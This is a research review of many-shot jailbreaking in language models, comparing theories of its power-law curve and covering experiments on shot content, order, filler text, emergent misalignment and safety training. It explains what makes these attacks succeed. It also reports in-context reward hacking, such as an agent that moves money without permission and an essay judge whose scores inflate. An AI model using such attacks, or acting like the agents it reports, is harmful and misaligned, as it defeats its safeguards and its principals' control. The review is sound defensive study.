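Xiong and colleagues' result appeared about half a year before the results on many-shot jailbreaking. Extrapolating it to prompts full of harmful examples would have predicted a power law with a floor and a steeper slope for larger models, the two main findings about the curve in Anil and colleagues' paper. They cite Xiong and colleagues and note the agreement. The extrapolation was plainly a better predictor of the curve's shape than the theories available in 2023, which gave the direction of the effect and, in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a sufficient prompt length.

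The extrapolation was much worse at predicting numbers. If all shots are about equally long, context length is proportional to the number of shots, so the slope should be around 0.5 for both. The measured slopes were about 0.08 on long harmful answers and 1.4 to 1.9 on the psychopathy items. The pattern also couldn't have been used to predict that harmful behaviour would return in a model trained to refuse, because Xiong and colleagues measured average loss on ordinary text, and safety training might have made harmful examples an exception. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues did address that question. Nobody seems to have published the extrapolation as a forecast, so it counts only as a result that someone could have derived in advance.

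Theorists can reasonably say that explaining a regularity of this kind is their job. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) takes a step towards an explanation by hypothesising that uncertainty about the next token in natural text falls as a power law in the length of the preceding context, down to a fixed value. The slope would then be a measurable property of the text. A similar measurement on many-shot dialogues could in principle give a slope before anyone runs the attack.

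### What the theorists can say in reply

Defenders of the Bayesian formula point out that its parameters can be interpreted. On the toy data, the fitted priors came out roughly equal, as they should have. But the efficiency coefficient k, which sets how much evidence each shot provides, is harder to trust. Suppose the complying source gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8. The log-odds rise by 0.46 per shot if the refusing source gives it 0.008 and k is 0.1, and also if the refusing source gives it 0.00008 and k is 0.05. With the same prior, the two versions predict probabilities within 0.01 of each other at every number of shots, so comparing raw probabilities, as Arora and colleagues did to score their fits, can hardly separate them. The data determine the prior well, but they determine k only as a product with the log of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities. On Llama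 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues' fitted k ranges from 0.03 on one of the personality tests to 1.54 on a logic benchmark, but it would be rash to conclude that a logic problem carries that much more evidence.

The forecasts from 5% of the curve are a better argument. The number of parameters may explain why the bounded and logistic formulas did badly there, but the plain power law has one fewer parameter than the Bayesian formula and still did worse. The result also held on a second set of toy models, which Arora and colleagues trained for equal numbers of steps instead of with equal compute (0.047 against 0.073). The Bayesian formula seems to be partly right about how these curves start. If that is also true of real models, it is useful to a developer who can use only short prompts.

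An account of averaging can also predict held-out data. Schaeffer and colleagues used theirs to predict the slope for repeated attempts from the spread of single-attempt success rates. On synthetic data with a known slope, this gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the averages. The method assumes only that attempts are independent, so it requires no assumption about what happens inside the model.

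The nearest equivalent for long prompts is *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), which covers harmless tasks. It fitted a formula in training compute and context length to observations with up to 10,000 tokens of context, then used the formula to predict the longer ones, with errors of 0.017 on arithmetic, 0.067 on common-sense reasoning and 0.006 on translation. However, fitting this formula doesn't require deciding whether the model averages, runs a regression or updates by Bayes' rule.

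## What the examples teach: content, order or length

Several formulas fit the same curve, so researchers have to vary something other than the number of shots to tell the theories apart. They can change the content of the shots, their order, or the amount of other text around them. Each theory implies something about all three changes, but researchers mostly did not write these implications down before the experiments.

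| Change to the prompt | Averaging | Regression | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots from another topic | Work if their average resembles that of on-topic shots | Work if they cover the features the final request depends on | Work if they point to a source that would grant the final request too |
| Same shots, new order | No effect | No effect, unless the model processes shots one at a time | No effect if shots are independent |
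| Harmless filler added | Can weaken refusal by diluting the start marker | Adds noise at most | No effect if filler is equally likely from every source |

The averaging column's entry on filler is based on the marker route, in which a growing prompt draws attention away from the contentless token at its start. Nonsense text would reduce attention to that token as much as harmful shots do.

### Examples from another topic

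Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with shots from different categories than the final request. When the request concerned deception, the attack failed if all the shots came from the discrimination category, but shots from every category except deception worked about as well as deception shots. They found the same pattern for most of the categories they tried, and diverse shots also mattered in their HarmBench replication.

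A Bayesian model with three possible assistants can explain this. Suppose the prior probability is 99.9% for an assistant that refuses all harmful requests, 0.09% for one that grants only discriminatory requests, and 0.01% for one that grants any request. Shots that show compliance with discriminatory requests rule out the first assistant but fit the other two equally well, so the second stays nine times as likely as the third. The chance of compliance with a deception request therefore never exceeds 10%, however many of these shots the prompt contains. Diverse shots also rule out the second assistant, so the chance approaches 100%.

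The regression view gives a similar answer. If every example has the input (1, 0), the learner can estimate the first coefficient but not the second, so its answer for the input (0, 1) is the same as with no examples. Diverse shots help if deception requests resemble some mixture of the other categories. Averaging explains the result less well, because shots on one topic should give a steadier average than mixed ones. It needs the further assumption that the single-topic average is in the wrong place.

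All of these explanations came after the result. The Bayesian one depends on the prior weight of the narrowly bad assistant, which nobody had measured. But it implies that success with narrow shots should level off well below 100%, and longer prompts could test this.

The benefit of diversity may not be general either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, compared six single-topic sets of harmful shots with a mixed set and found no consistent advantage for the mixture. They suggest that their result differs from that of Anil and colleagues because they took their shots from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Another possible reason is that Kim, Lee and colleagues began their prompts by telling the model that its safety rules were suspended, which left less for it to learn from the shots.

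### Long prompts without harmful examples

Kim and colleagues then asked whether the attack needs harmful examples. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They selected 50 plainly harmful requests that the models refused without any examples, ran each condition five times with the examples reshuffled, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. With only 50 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so modest differences between conditions are weak evidence.

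Under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, the models mostly resisted harmful shots until the prompt neared its maximum length, where attack success rose. Under the hostile instructions, attack success was high early on, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the maximum. The number of shots mattered little. Success climbed sharply at around 131,000 tokens whether the prompt held 128 long shots, 512 medium ones or a thousand or more short ones, and the number of shots changed only where the earlier decline began.

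The next experiment kept a hostile instruction but replaced the harmful shots with other text. On the Llama models, 512 harmless question-answer pairs worked better than harmful ones at every length. Pseudo-Latin placeholder text worked at least as well as harmful shots, and so did a single pair, harmful or harmless, repeated until the prompt was full. Ordinary essays were particularly effective on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model. The Qwen models resisted repeated pairs and placeholder text better than the Llama models did.

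Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main cause and that the attack exploits something beyond in-context learning. The claim about in-context learning is well supported for these models and instructions, because a model can't have learned to comply from placeholder text, which demonstrates no behaviour. The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that length is the main cause. The hostile instruction already asks for misbehaviour, so the filler only has to weaken the model's resistance to it, and length had much less effect with the ordinary instruction.

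One of their smaller experiments suggests two causes. As the learning theories predict, harmful shots made the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B more vulnerable, while it resisted harmless ones. The finished assistant showed the reverse. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. That training may have suppressed much of the learning from harmful shots but left another weakness, perhaps because most safety training uses short conversations.

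The finished assistant may also have still been learning. As the number of shots rose, the NLL of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily while the attack's success rate stayed close to zero. Slow learning could produce this pattern in its early stages. Kim and colleagues instead take it as a reason to distrust the NLL, which tends to fall in long prompts anyway. Comparing the NLL of the same harmful answer after harmful and after harmless shots would help to distinguish these explanations.

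No published theory predicted these results. The marker route comes closest because it allows filler to weaken a refusal that depends on the start of the prompt. It also allows repeated copies of one shot to have an effect, which plain averaging does not. But the marker's share of attention falls smoothly as the prompt grows, which doesn't obviously explain why success would peak, decline and rise again.

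### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Filler can't be the whole story, because changing the content of the shots has a large effect when their number stays fixed. In Dai and Patel's tests on four open models, some shots showed the assistant granting a harmful request and others showed it granting a harmless one. They set three hypotheses against each other:

- Only the total number of shots matters, because the model learns that this assistant complies with requests in general.
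- Only the number of harmful shots matters, because an assistant that helps with harmless requests is nothing new.
- Both numbers matter, and harmless shots either add to the effect of harmful ones (amplification) or reduce it (dilution).

To test the first hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 shots and varied the harmful share from none to all. Compliance changed with the share at every total on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, so the hypothesis fails for those models. It also failed when the harmless shots were rewrites of the harmful ones. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions became one about building a PC. The three models were therefore responding to the harmfulness of the requests, not their topic or wording. Dai and Patel draw the same conclusion about the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

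For the other two hypotheses, they held the number of harmful shots N_h at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless shots N_b, and fitted

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

A β₂ of zero means that harmless shots have no effect. The last column below gives each estimate as the effect of adding 32 harmless shots.

| Model | β₂ | p-value | Odds of compliance after 32 harmless shots |
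|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | below 0.001 | Multiplied by 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | below 0.001 | Multiplied by 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.11 | Multiplied by 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 0.011 | Multiplied by 1.12 |

On Gemma, a compliance rate of 50% would fall to about 33%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a rate of 10% would rise to about 11%, a change detectable only because the regression uses about 42,000 replies. On Llama, dilution could outweigh the effect of the harmful shots. The model complied 33.8% of the time with no shots, and about ten percentage points less often with 16 harmful and 48 harmless shots.

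This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless shots weakened the same Llama model. The most likely reason is again the hostile instruction, which Dai and Patel did not use. If so, harmless shots reinforce ordinary caution when nothing else in the prompt opposes it, but weaken it when the prompt opens with a demand to misbehave.

The Bayesian account can accommodate every row of the table, so it does not predict which result will occur. If a well-behaved assistant and a compromised one are equally likely to answer a harmless request, a harmless shot carries no evidence and β₂ is zero. But the request is also evidence. If half the requests in a compromised dialogue are harmless, compared with nearly all of those in an ordinary dialogue, each harmless shot roughly halves the odds that the dialogue is compromised, which gives dilution. If the alternative to a compromised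 assistant is one that is reluctant to help with anything, harmless shots make compliance more likely.

If models average over their shots, harmless shots should pull the average away from the harmful ones and dilute their effect in any model that the harmful ones influence. This holds for Llama and Gemma but not for OLMo. OLMo's compliance rose with the harmful share but barely changed when Dai and Patel added harmless shots.

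They also tested whether models learn compliance and style together. They began every response in the shots with the same short prefix, such as "Answer:", and measured how often the model copied it. Llama copied this neutral prefix in 87% of its refusals, so it learned the format without complying. Gemma's use of the prefix was tied to compliance. When the prefix was a phrase agreeing to help, Gemma used it in 52% of its compliant replies and 0.1% of its refusals. The same phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. A theory in which the shots select a single task would have to treat "uses this format" and "grants harmful requests" as separate tasks for Llama, and none of the theories predicts when that separation is needed.

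### Why the last examples count most

The order of the shots mattered about as much as their content. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless shots in five ways. On the three susceptible models, compliance was highest when the harmful shots came last, next to the final request. Alternating and random orders came second. Compliance was lowest, and nearly the same, when the harmful shots came first or in the middle with 16 harmless ones on either side. Putting the harmful shots last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B showed no meaningful difference.

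When 16 of the 64 shots were harmful, Gemma complied with 51% of requests if the harmful shots came last. In the other arrangements it complied with 22% to 32%, not far from its rate with no shots. In one exception, with 48 harmful shots, Gemma complied slightly more often when they alternated with the harmless ones than when they came last.

Plain averaging and the Bayesian account with a fixed source both ignore order, so they predict that reordering the examples makes no difference. LLaMA 7B was sensitive to the order of eight examples, and order evidently still matters in longer prompts when the shots are mixed.

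Defenders of the theory can relax the assumption that a dialogue has a fixed source. If a dialogue can change character partway through, recent shots are better evidence about what comes next, so a learner should give them more weight. The simplest version multiplies a shot's weight by a constant, say 0.8, for each step back from the final request. The last 16 shots then have 97% of the total weight, which explains why harmful-first and harmful-in-the-middle gave similar results. But the total weight can never exceed five times that of the most recent shot, and 20 shots already reach 99% of that limit. Claude 2.0's compliance kept rising up to 205 shots, so the weight of earlier shots can't fall this quickly for that model.

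A slower discount fits better. Suppose the shot k places from the end gets a weight of 1/k. With 64 shots, the harmful half has 86% of the weight when it comes last, 23% in the middle and 14% when it comes first, which is roughly the order Dai and Patel observed. In a prompt with only harmful shots, the total weight grows as the logarithm of n, and log-odds that grow logarithmically produce a power law. The same assumption would therefore account for both the recency effect and the shape of the many-shot curve. However, the 1/k weighting was chosen here after the fact, because it fits these results. A proper test would move a single block of harmful shots back through a long harmless prompt, a few places at a time.

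Recency is less of a problem for the curves themselves, because Anil and colleagues' prompts had no block of harmless examples to put last. But it complicates any interpretation of the fitted numbers, because an "amount of evidence per shot" estimated from such a prompt averages over recent shots that matter a great deal and distant ones that may hardly matter.

### From narrow examples to broad misbehaviour

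In the topic-mismatch experiment, the effect of narrow shots did not generalize from one kind of harmful request to another. On some newer models, narrow shots have had much broader effects. Emergent misalignment was first found in fine-tuning, where training a model on one kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues showed that bad examples in a prompt can do the same without training. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that the effect grew when they told the model to prioritize the context.

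Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, object that "context" is too vague a term. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions on broader subjects. The same advice, word for word, appeared as an assistant's earlier answers in one condition and as documents to consult in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies.

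Across ten sets of examples, presenting the advice as the assistant's own answers raised the rate of misaligned replies by 30 percentage points for finance and 32 for sports. When the advice was presented in documents, the rate stayed below 1%. After the researchers removed every question that touched on money, danger, health or crime, the rates were still 29% and 31%, compared with about 1% for documents. For instance, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

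Documents also caused misalignment when the prompt included an instruction to continue the pattern and attitude of the text. On the same unrelated questions, harmful documents with that instruction produced 54% misaligned replies, and safe documents of matching length produced none. Harmful content and a cue to continue it both seem necessary, although Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same result in that test. On some models, it also matters who appears to have written the text. Grok 4.1 continued harmful text in 19% to 35% of replies when it came from the assistant and in under 2% when it came from a software tool, while Gemini continued it about equally often from either source.

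The Bayesian account explains the contrast with documents well. A well-behaved assistant is as likely as a bad one to be given a bad document, so the document is no evidence about the assistant, whereas a record of the assistant's own answers is. Someone could have derived this from the 2021 theory. But the theory doesn't determine how far the misbehaviour spreads. In the example with three assistants, discrimination shots never unlocked deception because the narrowly bad assistant had nine times the prior weight of the broadly bad one. With those weights reversed, the same shots would unlock nearly everything. The account can therefore fit the results for Claude 2.0 and Gemini equally well, but it didn't predict either of them.

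The effect of adding examples is harder to explain, because in one case it was the opposite of what all the theories predict. When the examples gave reckless financial advice, about 40% of Gemini's replies were misaligned after two to eight examples, 27% after 16 and 8% after 64, as refusals became more common. When the examples were false statements, the rate rose from 3% at two examples to 16% at four and then stayed between 9% and 17%. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could have caused the decline. If the decline is replicated, a Bayesian might reply that 64 reckless answers in a row are more likely to come from somebody attacking the model than from a reckless assistant. This is plausible, but it is again an explanation proposed after the result was known.

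Liu and colleagues found no misaligned replies from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, but with only 32 replies per condition, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples.

Work on fine-tuning suggests how a theory might forecast the spread. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the model's internal activity before any harmful training. The further away a question was, the less misaligned the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Researchers could use the same measurement to rank which requests a set of shots is most likely to get the model to answer, and publish the ranking before running the attack.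 The forecast might fail, because Li and colleagues found no such relationship when they made a model misbehave by prompting it to adopt an evil persona.

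## Whether safety training changes the starting point or the rate of learning

A developer can try to stop many-shot jailbreaking by training the model further. In Bayesian terms, this training could lower the prior, so that the model starts out less likely to misbehave, or it could reduce how much the model learns from each example. Reducing learning would be much more useful, because an attacker can overcome a low prior with a longer prompt. Arora and colleagues claim that post-training only lowers the prior. Anil and colleagues had already reported something very similar about their fitted curves.

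### Training Claude to resist the attack

Anil and colleagues measured the many-shot curve at several stages of ordinary post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and a second model trained on preferences between replies scores them. As training went on, the NLL of harmful answers rose, increasing the intercept C. But the slope α did not fall, so additional examples kept making harmful answers more likely.

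Reinforcement learning might have raised the NLL simply by changing how strongly the model concentrates probability on its most likely words, which would make any text written by someone else less likely under the model. To check this, the researchers recomputed Claude 2.0's NLLs on the insult task with six settings of the temperature, which controls this concentration. Even the best setting lowered the curve only slightly compared with the rise during reinforcement learning.

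"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also describes training models specifically against the attack. The supervised fine-tuning data consisted of prompts of 1 to 10 shots in which the example questions, the example answers and the final request could each be harmful or benign, but the final answer was always benign. Models were trained on up to about a billion tokens and tested on prompts of up to 30 shots. Harmful replies started out less likely after this training, but the slope, the rate at which they became more likely with more shots, hardly changed.

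The reinforcement learning experiment used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. Whenever the attack worked during training, the scoring model penalized the harmful reply. Again, the intercept rose and the slope did not change.

In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning flattened the slope for benign answers but not the slope for harmful answers, the one that matters for safety. After enough fine-tuning, examples of good behaviour no longer made a good answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers without them.

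The evidence for an unchanged slope has some weaknesses. In the targeted experiments, the plotted NLLs of harmful answers range only from about 250 to 330, and over that range multiplying a curve by a constant looks much like adding a constant to it. For example, multiplying a curve that falls from 290 to 250 by 1.1 gives 319 and 275, while adding 29 gives 319 and 279. An added constant would mean a higher floor (K), which no number of shots can overcome. Anil and colleagues report no significant change in K, but prompts of 30 shots provide little information about where a curve will level off.

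Reinforcement learning also raised the NLL of benign answers. The researchers suggest this happened because the model's own replies had drifted from the wording of the test answers. The same drift probably affected the harmful answers. If so, part of the higher intercept reflects a change of style rather than greater reluctance to give harmful answers.

### How many more examples an attacker needs

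With K = 0, the number of shots needed to bring the NLL down to a target L is

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

If training multiplies C by 1.5, the attacker needs 1.5^(1/α) times as many shots.

| Slope α | Multiplier | An attack that took 100 shots now takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (similar to the psychopathy items) | 1.3 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 225 |
| 0.1 (similar to the long harmful answers) | 58 | about 5,800 |

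A higher intercept therefore protects most when the model learns slowly from examples. At roughly 340 tokens per shot, about the length Anil and colleagues used, making a 205-shot attack 58 times longer would take 4 million tokens. They acknowledge that raising the intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window. However, some windows had reached 10 million tokens by the time of their paper, and an attacker can combine the examples with another jailbreak that lowers C. Lowering C by a third would remove the need for the extra length.

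Changing the slope, α, has a much larger effect. With C = 10 and α = 0.5, a yes/no answer reaches its transition point at about 210 shots. Halving α squares that number, to about 43,000, and with α = 0 the answer never reaches the transition point.

The 58-fold delay also depends on the shallow slope being real. A high floor may hide a faster decline in the rest of the NLL. If the part above the floor falls as 1/n, multiplying C by 1.5 means the attacker needs only 1.5 times as many shots.

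In the simple Bayesian model, with one complying source and one refusing source, lowering the prior on the complying source adds a fixed number of shots to an attack rather than multiplying the number needed. If each shot doubles the odds of the complying source, a thousandfold lower prior adds only about ten shots, however many the attack already needed. To test this, researchers could record how many shots an attack needs to reach several levels of NLL before and after safety training. A constant difference between the two counts would support the simple Bayesian model, and a constant ratio would support the power law.

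Lowering the prior can also change the slope. If the odds double with each shot, the log-log slope at 10 shots is about 1.0 when the prior odds are one in a million and 0.5 when they are one in a billion, so a change in the prior alone would look like slower learning. The slope would stay the same past the transition point if the odds grew as a power of the number of shots. It would also barely change if wording made up nearly all of the NLL, because the choice to comply would then have little effect on the total. This seems to be true of the long answers in these experiments, so their unchanged slope is compatible with the Bayesian account but is weak evidence for it.

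### Warnings in the prompt

Developers can also add text to the prompt before the model processes it. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this on Claude 2.0, using 205 shots and requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals to the start of the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding a warning about jailbreaks to both the start and the end reduced it to 2%.

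The refusals divided the attacker's odds of success by about 1.3, and the warning divided them by about 77. Position may account for much of the difference. The refusals came before the attacker's examples, far from the final request, while part of the warning came right after that request. Chen and colleagues also sharply reduced the success of attacks with a single refused request, which came after the attacker's examples.

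The warning might only have changed the starting point. The pattern was similar in shorter prompts, but the researchers did not report a slope with the warning in place. If the warning subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds, and the odds keep growing with the number of shots as they did in the undefended deception tests, an attacker could offset this with roughly 20 to 30 times as many examples. The researchers also left open whether such warnings make the model worse at legitimate tasks.

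### Fine-tuning the toy models

Arora and colleagues tested which parts of their Bayesian formula change under post-training. They took the small transformers they had trained on five artificial sources and fine-tuned each on text from a single favoured source. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data. They then refitted the formula and compared the prior weights with the probabilities the model gave to correct answers on each source, which they treat as a measure of its knowledge of the task.

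Beyond a certain amount of supervised fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened, but their knowledge of the other four sources began to deteriorate at about the same amount of fine-tuning as in smaller models. In this toy setting, light fine-tuning therefore changes mainly the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also changes what the models know about the other sources.

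Such experiments can easily mislead about the effect of model size. In a second set of models, all trained for the same number of steps, the small ones seemed to lose their knowledge of the other sources much sooner than the large ones. The small models had been undertrained, and most of the difference disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same amount of compute.

They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of good and bad continuations to widen the gap between their probabilities. The good continuations came from the favoured source and the bad ones from the other four. DPO reduced the models' knowledge of all five sources, including the favoured one. This is a known side effect of DPO, which can widen the gap while lowering both probabilities.

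All four formulas fit the data worse after post-training. The Bayesian formula's average error rose from 0.028 after pretraining to 0.070 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, and the other three had similar errors. On the 16-layer model, the error was 0.029 after the least supervised fine-tuning and 0.113 after the most. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the error is expressed as a fraction of the average probability, and fine-tuning lowers the probabilities on the suppressed sources. Even so, the fitted priors are hardest to trust in the models that post-training changed most.

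### Comparing Llama before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues then compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the post-trained version. Post-training lowered the fitted prior for harmful compliance and for the three malign personality traits. With enough examples, the fitted posterior still rose to nearly 100% in both versions. They concluded that post-training changes only the prior over tasks, not the model's knowledge of them.

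Their other fitted numbers do not support the word "merely". The table compares the efficiency coefficient k and the limiting probability, which the probability of the shown answer approaches as examples accumulate. The ranges cover both the trait and its opposite.

| Dataset | k, pretrained | k, assistant | Limiting probability, pretrained | Limiting probability, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
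| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

On the personality tests, k fell by more than half. This suggests that the assistant learned less from each example, but the fits don't determine k precisely enough to be sure. The limiting probabilities are easier to interpret. The pretrained model's limits are not much better than chance on a two-answer question, so it barely picked up the traits, while the assistant picked them up almost completely.

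On HarmBench, by contrast, the limiting probability of a reply that opens with "Here is how" fell from 85% to 39%, which raised the NLL floor from 0.17 to 0.94. Anil and colleagues list a higher floor, along with a lower slope, as what an effective defence should produce. The test counts only that opening, so the assistant may just be complying in different words, and the formulas fit HarmBench poorly. Still, these numbers are a poor basis for concluding that post-training changes only the prior. Wolf and colleagues found that each bad sentence counted for more in the Llama 2 chat model than in the pretrained one, which is also some evidence against that conclusion.

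The toy experiments did not predict the Llama result. Arora and colleagues fitted the formula separately to the Llama data, then cited the toy models as further evidence for the same conclusion. They already knew that Claude's slope had persisted through post-training. The toy models had also produced more than one pattern, so if Llama's task knowledge had clearly changed, the heavily fine-tuned toy models would have matched that result too.

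They suggest that instruction tuning leaves task knowledge intact because it uses so little compute compared with pretraining. If so, assistants with much heavier post-training should lose some of their ability to relearn bad behaviour from examples. Researchers could use the toy models to estimate how much post-training causes this loss, publish the estimate, and then test models with less and more post-training than that.

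### A case in which the slope flattened

Ackerman and Panickssery did change the slope by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B assistant on about 4,000 examples, some of them many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The attacks contained 8 to 65 insults or 8 to 49 harmful answers, and half of the attacks used invented labels for the user and assistant. They also included ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles in the training data to preserve the model's other abilities.

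They tested the result with up to 48 shots and measured how much the logarithm of the NLL changed with each doubling of the number of shots. On insults, the change went from −0.013 before fine-tuning to +0.001 afterwards. On two sets of harmful requests not used in training, it was +0.010 and +0.002 after fine-tuning. A positive value means that more examples made the harmful answer slightly less likely. On harmful requests from the same source as the training data, the change was still −0.011, less than half the original slope.

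The replies also improved after fine-tuning. At maximum length, the two language-model judges rated 1% to 4% of replies to harmful requests inappropriate, down from at least 21%. On insults, they rated at most 3% inappropriate, down from at least 96%.

The length of the training prompts may explain the conflict with the Claude results. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 shots and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested within the range of lengths they had trained on. But length may not explain everything, because the Claude slope did not generally flatten over a range that included the training lengths. The amount of training doesn't explain the conflict either, since the Llama examples contained at most about 33 million tokens, far fewer than the billion or so used on Claude.

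Ackerman and Panickssery believe their result depended on the invented labels, since without them the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The two groups also used different models, and Meta had reportedly already trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Fine-tuning one model with and without the labels, on both short and long prompts, would help separate these explanations.

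The fine-tuned Llama could still learn a harmless task from examples. Without any instructions, it labelled strings of ones and zeros as odd or even about as well as it had before fine-tuning. This suggests that a defence need not damage ordinary in-context learning, as Anil and colleagues had feared it might, though the result comes from one small task and the training data included similar puzzles. In ordinary long conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18% to 23%, seemingly mainly because of style.

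A Bayesian can explain the flattened slope if the model has learned about a new kind of dialogue, in which a run of harmful answers ends in a refusal. More harmful examples would then be evidence that a refusal comes next, which would explain the slightly positive slopes. This explanation is reasonable, but it is incompatible with the claim that post-training changes only the prior.

### How far the claim of an unchanged slope still holds

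Dai and Patel repeated their test of added harmless examples on OLMo-3.1-32B at three stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, adding 32 harmless examples multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. The examples had no detectable effect after DPO or after the final stage of reinforcement learning, though the final stage lowered compliance overall.

So DPO coincided with a change in how the model responded to examples, which a lower prior alone would not produce. This loosely resembles the toy finding that DPO alters more than the prior. But the evidence comes from one training run of one model, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of the data used with it. It also covers only harmless examples, and Dai and Patel do not report how the slope for harmful examples changed between stages.

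Fine-tuning can change the slope, since it flattened the slope on Llama 3.1 8B, at least up to 48 shots. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the NLL might start to fall in longer prompts than they could test. On the one dataset where it was still falling, they project that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 shots, which would need about four times as much text as their 8,192-token context window holds.

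The claim still holds for the Claude 2.0 family under the training that Anil and colleagues tried, subject to the reservations about wording and the floor. It is untested for OLMo and GPT-OSS-20B because Dai and Patel counted refusals instead of measuring negative log-likelihood.

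## Reward hacking that appears across an episode: the experiments

Researchers use the name in-context reward hacking for three different set-ups, and a theory could explain one but fail on another. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, use it for harmful side effects, where the model does damage while getting better at its stated goal. Jane Pan and colleagues, a separate team, studied inflated scores in an essay experiment. McKee-Reid and colleagues studied cheating on tasks that offer no honest way to earn a high reward.

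### Side effects that grow with feedback

Alexander Pan and colleagues start from the fact that a deployed model's outputs change the world, and the results become part of the model's later input. They distinguish two processes. In output-refinement, the model keeps revising a piece of work. In their example, an agent whose goal is to increase engagement on Twitter can retrieve its previous tweets into the prompt and make them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In policy-refinement, the model changes its general approach, for instance after an error message. An agent that can't pay a bill because an account is empty might move money from another account without asking.

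The slides for the conference talk *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* report that both effects grew with more rounds of feedback. A test with one prompt and one reply would therefore underestimate the problem. The slides recommend that evaluators run more rounds, simulate several feedback loops and insert unusual events. Neither larger models nor better prompts solved the problem. People may forget to state a safety constraint, and models may not follow the constraints they are given.

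Jane Pan and colleagues point out that the Twitter experiment used simulated humans, so it is only indirect evidence about real readers. They also note that it doesn't fit the usual definition of reward hacking, which concerns a single goal and an imperfect measure of it. The Twitter agent does achieve its goal of raising engagement, but it harms something its instructions left out.

### A writer and a judge with a shared history

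Jane Pan and colleagues tested the usual definition by giving the same rubric to the model judging the essays and to the human graders. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both writer and judge, with different instructions for each role, and revised every essay five times. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, gave an overall score and suggested changes. Then 23 paid graders with a background in the humanities scored the essays. Three graded each essay, and no grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

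The GPT-3.5 judge and the human graders roughly agreed about the original essays. The judge's scores then rose well above the graders' scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the history, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the repeated exchange, not simply from using a language model as a judge.

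Individual scores were noisy, though. In one published example, the writer's second revision reworded the opening paragraph and added two sentences about leadership at the end, and the judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. The writer then returned the text unchanged, and the judge cut the detail score from 9 to 7.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge also gave the essays higher scores than the human graders did in the middle rounds, but the human scores later rose, which narrowed the gap.

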